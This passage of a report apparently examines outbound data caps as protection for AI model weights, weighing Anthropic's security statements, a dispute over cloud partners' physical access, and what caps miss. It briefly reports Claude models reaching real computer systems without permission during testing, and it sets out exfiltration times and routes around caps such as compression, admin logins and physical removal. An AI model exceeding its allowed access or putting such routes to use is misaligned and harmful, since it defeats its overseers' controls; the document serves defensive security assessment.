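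The assessor also has to find out how easily someone could lift the cap. If one administrator can raise it remotely, a thief needs only that person's login to do the same. The record of past changes is worth checking, including emergency increases and the dates they ended. If the developer says that hardware enforces the cap, the assessor needs to ask whether software can change the limit, as it can on an ordinary network switch.

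A test result is more convincing than a description of the cap if it gives the date, how much data the testers tried to send and how much got out. Testing helps because environments that seem closed can be open. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into real computer systems without permission on three occasions during testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models could reach the internet because another organization had misconfigured the test environment. Those incidents did not involve stolen weights, but a similar mistake could give the servers that hold weights an outbound route whose traffic isn't counted toward the cap.

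If the cap is only meant to delay a theft, the developer's speed of response matters as much as the cap. A minimum theft time of 7.5 days does not help a team that takes ten days to notice a theft and cut the connection.

### How far Anthropic's statements answer them

The next table applies these questions to the security chapter of the May 2025 report and the weight security appendix of the February 2026 report.

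| Question | What Anthropic wrote | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| What does the boundary enclose? | "Secure computing environments where AI model weights reside" | In part |
| How does the cap compare with the smallest usable copy? | The weights are "multi-terabyte", with no figure for the cap | No |
| Which flows are exempt? | In 2025 it was still reducing exceptions to its security controls in general | No |
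| Who can raise the cap? | Infrastructure changes go through a security review | In part |
| Does hardware enforce it? | The restrictions are "network-level" | In part |
| When did someone last test it? | Outside experts regularly simulate attacks, but it gave no results for the cap | No |
| Does it cover weights on cloud partners' machines? | Partners must have equivalent controls, but its list of examples includes no cap | In part |

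"Network-level" suggests that network equipment enforces the limits rather than each server, which would be safer. But the phrase could describe either a switch that staff can reconfigure remotely or a slow cable. Anthropic also refers to limiting transfer rates, which could mean a cap on speed with no limit on daily volume.

The size of the cap is the most important missing detail, and outsiders can infer only a little about it. Anthropic serves the public, so the cap at each site has to allow the traffic its customers need, which probably puts it far above RAND's SL4 example. If a site sent out 1 TB a day and its cap were set at that level, a 3 TB model would take three days to steal, or 18 hours if it were compressed from 8 bits per parameter to 2. Anthropic's sites may send much more or much less than 1 TB a day.

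An assessor should also check which attackers the developer aims to stop. In February 2026, Anthropic aimed to protect its ASL-3 models against most non-state attackers. It excluded state-sponsored programs that specifically target it, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. It wrote that stopping such attackers would take more investment in security than it had made so far. A hard limit on outbound data could still slow them down, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its cap would stop them.

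Developers have good reasons to keep some answers secret. A thief who knows how much traffic sets off an alarm can stay just below that level, and Anthropic withholds parts of its risk reports for public safety. The cap itself is less sensitive, because a sound cap limits even a thief who knows the number.

Outside reviewers could check the details in private. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic gives nearly complete versions of its risk reports to reviewers, who may publish their criticisms but not confidential details such as a model's size. A reviewer could report that stealing the smallest usable copy would take at least a week, without revealing the size of the model or the cap.

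Anthropic requires such a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers need to assess the risk, or when the trust that helps oversee the company requests one. It looks for reviewers experienced in testing models for dangerous abilities. They may not know how to test a network limit, although Anthropic can assign different sections to different specialists. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but it doesn't measure how well the safeguards work.

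### The dispute over cloud partners

Anthropic offers its main models directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Some of those companies' staff can physically reach the machines that hold the weights. In November 2025, a critic argued that this access probably put Anthropic in breach of its own security standard.

The policy then in force promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. The critic pointed out that all three cloud companies could have such teams, and that Claude's weights were in many of their ordinary data centers. If an executive at one of them ordered a theft, its specialists would have almost unlimited physical access to the servers, and it is very hard to protect a computer's memory from someone with that access. The critic didn't think a theft was likely, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt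 worth the risk in the following year.

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every environment where the company deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud partners, but could not discuss particular partnerships. Much of the remaining argument was about the meaning of "insider". According to its policy change log (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders in May 2025 from the attackers that ASL-3 has to stop. Before then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access.

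Another member of Anthropic's staff argued that this change put the critic's scenario out of scope. The critic answered that few readers would count employees of Amazon or Google as Anthropic insiders. The staff member explained that "insider" was meant to cover people with authorized access to the weights, including any at partner companies. Cloud employees who could reach the machines but had no such authorization were therefore still attackers that Anthropic had to stop. The staff member had the impression that the company was well protected against them, but did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' security.

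Another participant noted that Amazon designs its servers so that none of its staff can log in and read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. The critic replied that people with physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. Anthropic had itself published a paper on the measures data centers would need to resist physical attacks, and the critic believed that most of them were not yet standard.

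Neither side produced evidence about a particular data center, so the exchange doesn't settle whether Anthropic met its standard. The critic had a stronger case about the wording, because access to a machine that processes weights is different from permission to access the weights. Anthropic used much the same definition in its February 2026 risk report and didn't specify whether an insider has to work for the company.

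An outbound cap offers little protection against someone who can open a server, because they may be able to copy the weights onto a drive and carry it out. The cloud company may also run the network equipment at the edge of its buildings, so its staff might be able to raise or bypass a limit there. The assessor should therefore ask the developer and the cloud company who controls the limiter. The answer may be simpler in data centers that Anthropic builds for itself. In October 2026, Anthropic added a security goal for physically protecting data centers, citing its own construction plans.

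### What a sound cap does not stop

An intruder who can't steal a copy of the model may still be able to use it on the developer's servers. An intruder who diverted 0.1% of the reference site's output would get 500 million tokens a day without buying any chips. The cap would not stop this, because the tokens would leave as ordinary replies. Unlike the theft of a copy, this misuse ends once the developer notices it and shuts the intruder out.

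By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for threats. In the summer of 2026, the company's offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's risk report.

A cap on outbound data also can't prevent an intruder from altering the weights, because the new values are inbound data. Anthropic expects that very sophisticated attackers may one day try this to sabotage its models or make them serve the attackers' goals. It has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing the prototype, the company began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which has so far exposed one harmless error.

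Physical theft bypasses the network. A 250 GB copy of the weights fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, so a developer also needs encrypted storage, searches and controls on who can enter.

Small files get out quickly even under a strict cap. The next table compares a 2-bit copy of the reference site's model with smaller targets. The small model has 14 billion parameters at about 2 bits each, and the research notes are 100 pages of plain text.

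| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 TB a day | At 36 GB a day | At 340 MB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit copy of the large model | 250 GB | 6 hours | 1 week | 2 years |
| Small model | 3.7 GB | 5 minutes | 2.5 hours | 11 days |
| Adapter | 100 MB | 9 seconds | 4 minutes | 7 hours |
| Research notes | 300 KB | Under a second | Under a second | 76 seconds |

A site that runs only a small model or an adapter may send out less data and so could have a lower cap, but the weights are also smaller, so the lower cap may not protect them well enough. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* considers a team of about 20 people who use a public model with a private adapter and receive 0.7 GB of output a day. Adapters are typically 10 to 200 MB, so at that rate a thief could take one in 20 minutes to seven hours.

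Developers may also protect smaller models less. The most capable base model for the fine-tuned models that Anthropic listed in February 2026 was Claude Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic did not require ASL-3 protections for it. An assessor can't assume that a cap on the servers holding a developer's largest models also covers its smaller ones.

A rival can imitate a model's abilities without stealing any files, by training its own model on the stronger model's replies. This is called distillation, and the cap has to let those replies out. Checks for hidden messages would find nothing wrong, because the replies are genuine. A training set of 10 billion tokens would take up 20 GB as token numbers, or 2% of what the reference site sends out in a day. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. To catch distillation,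 a developer has to look at who is using its service and for what, for example by searching for linked accounts that send many similar requests.
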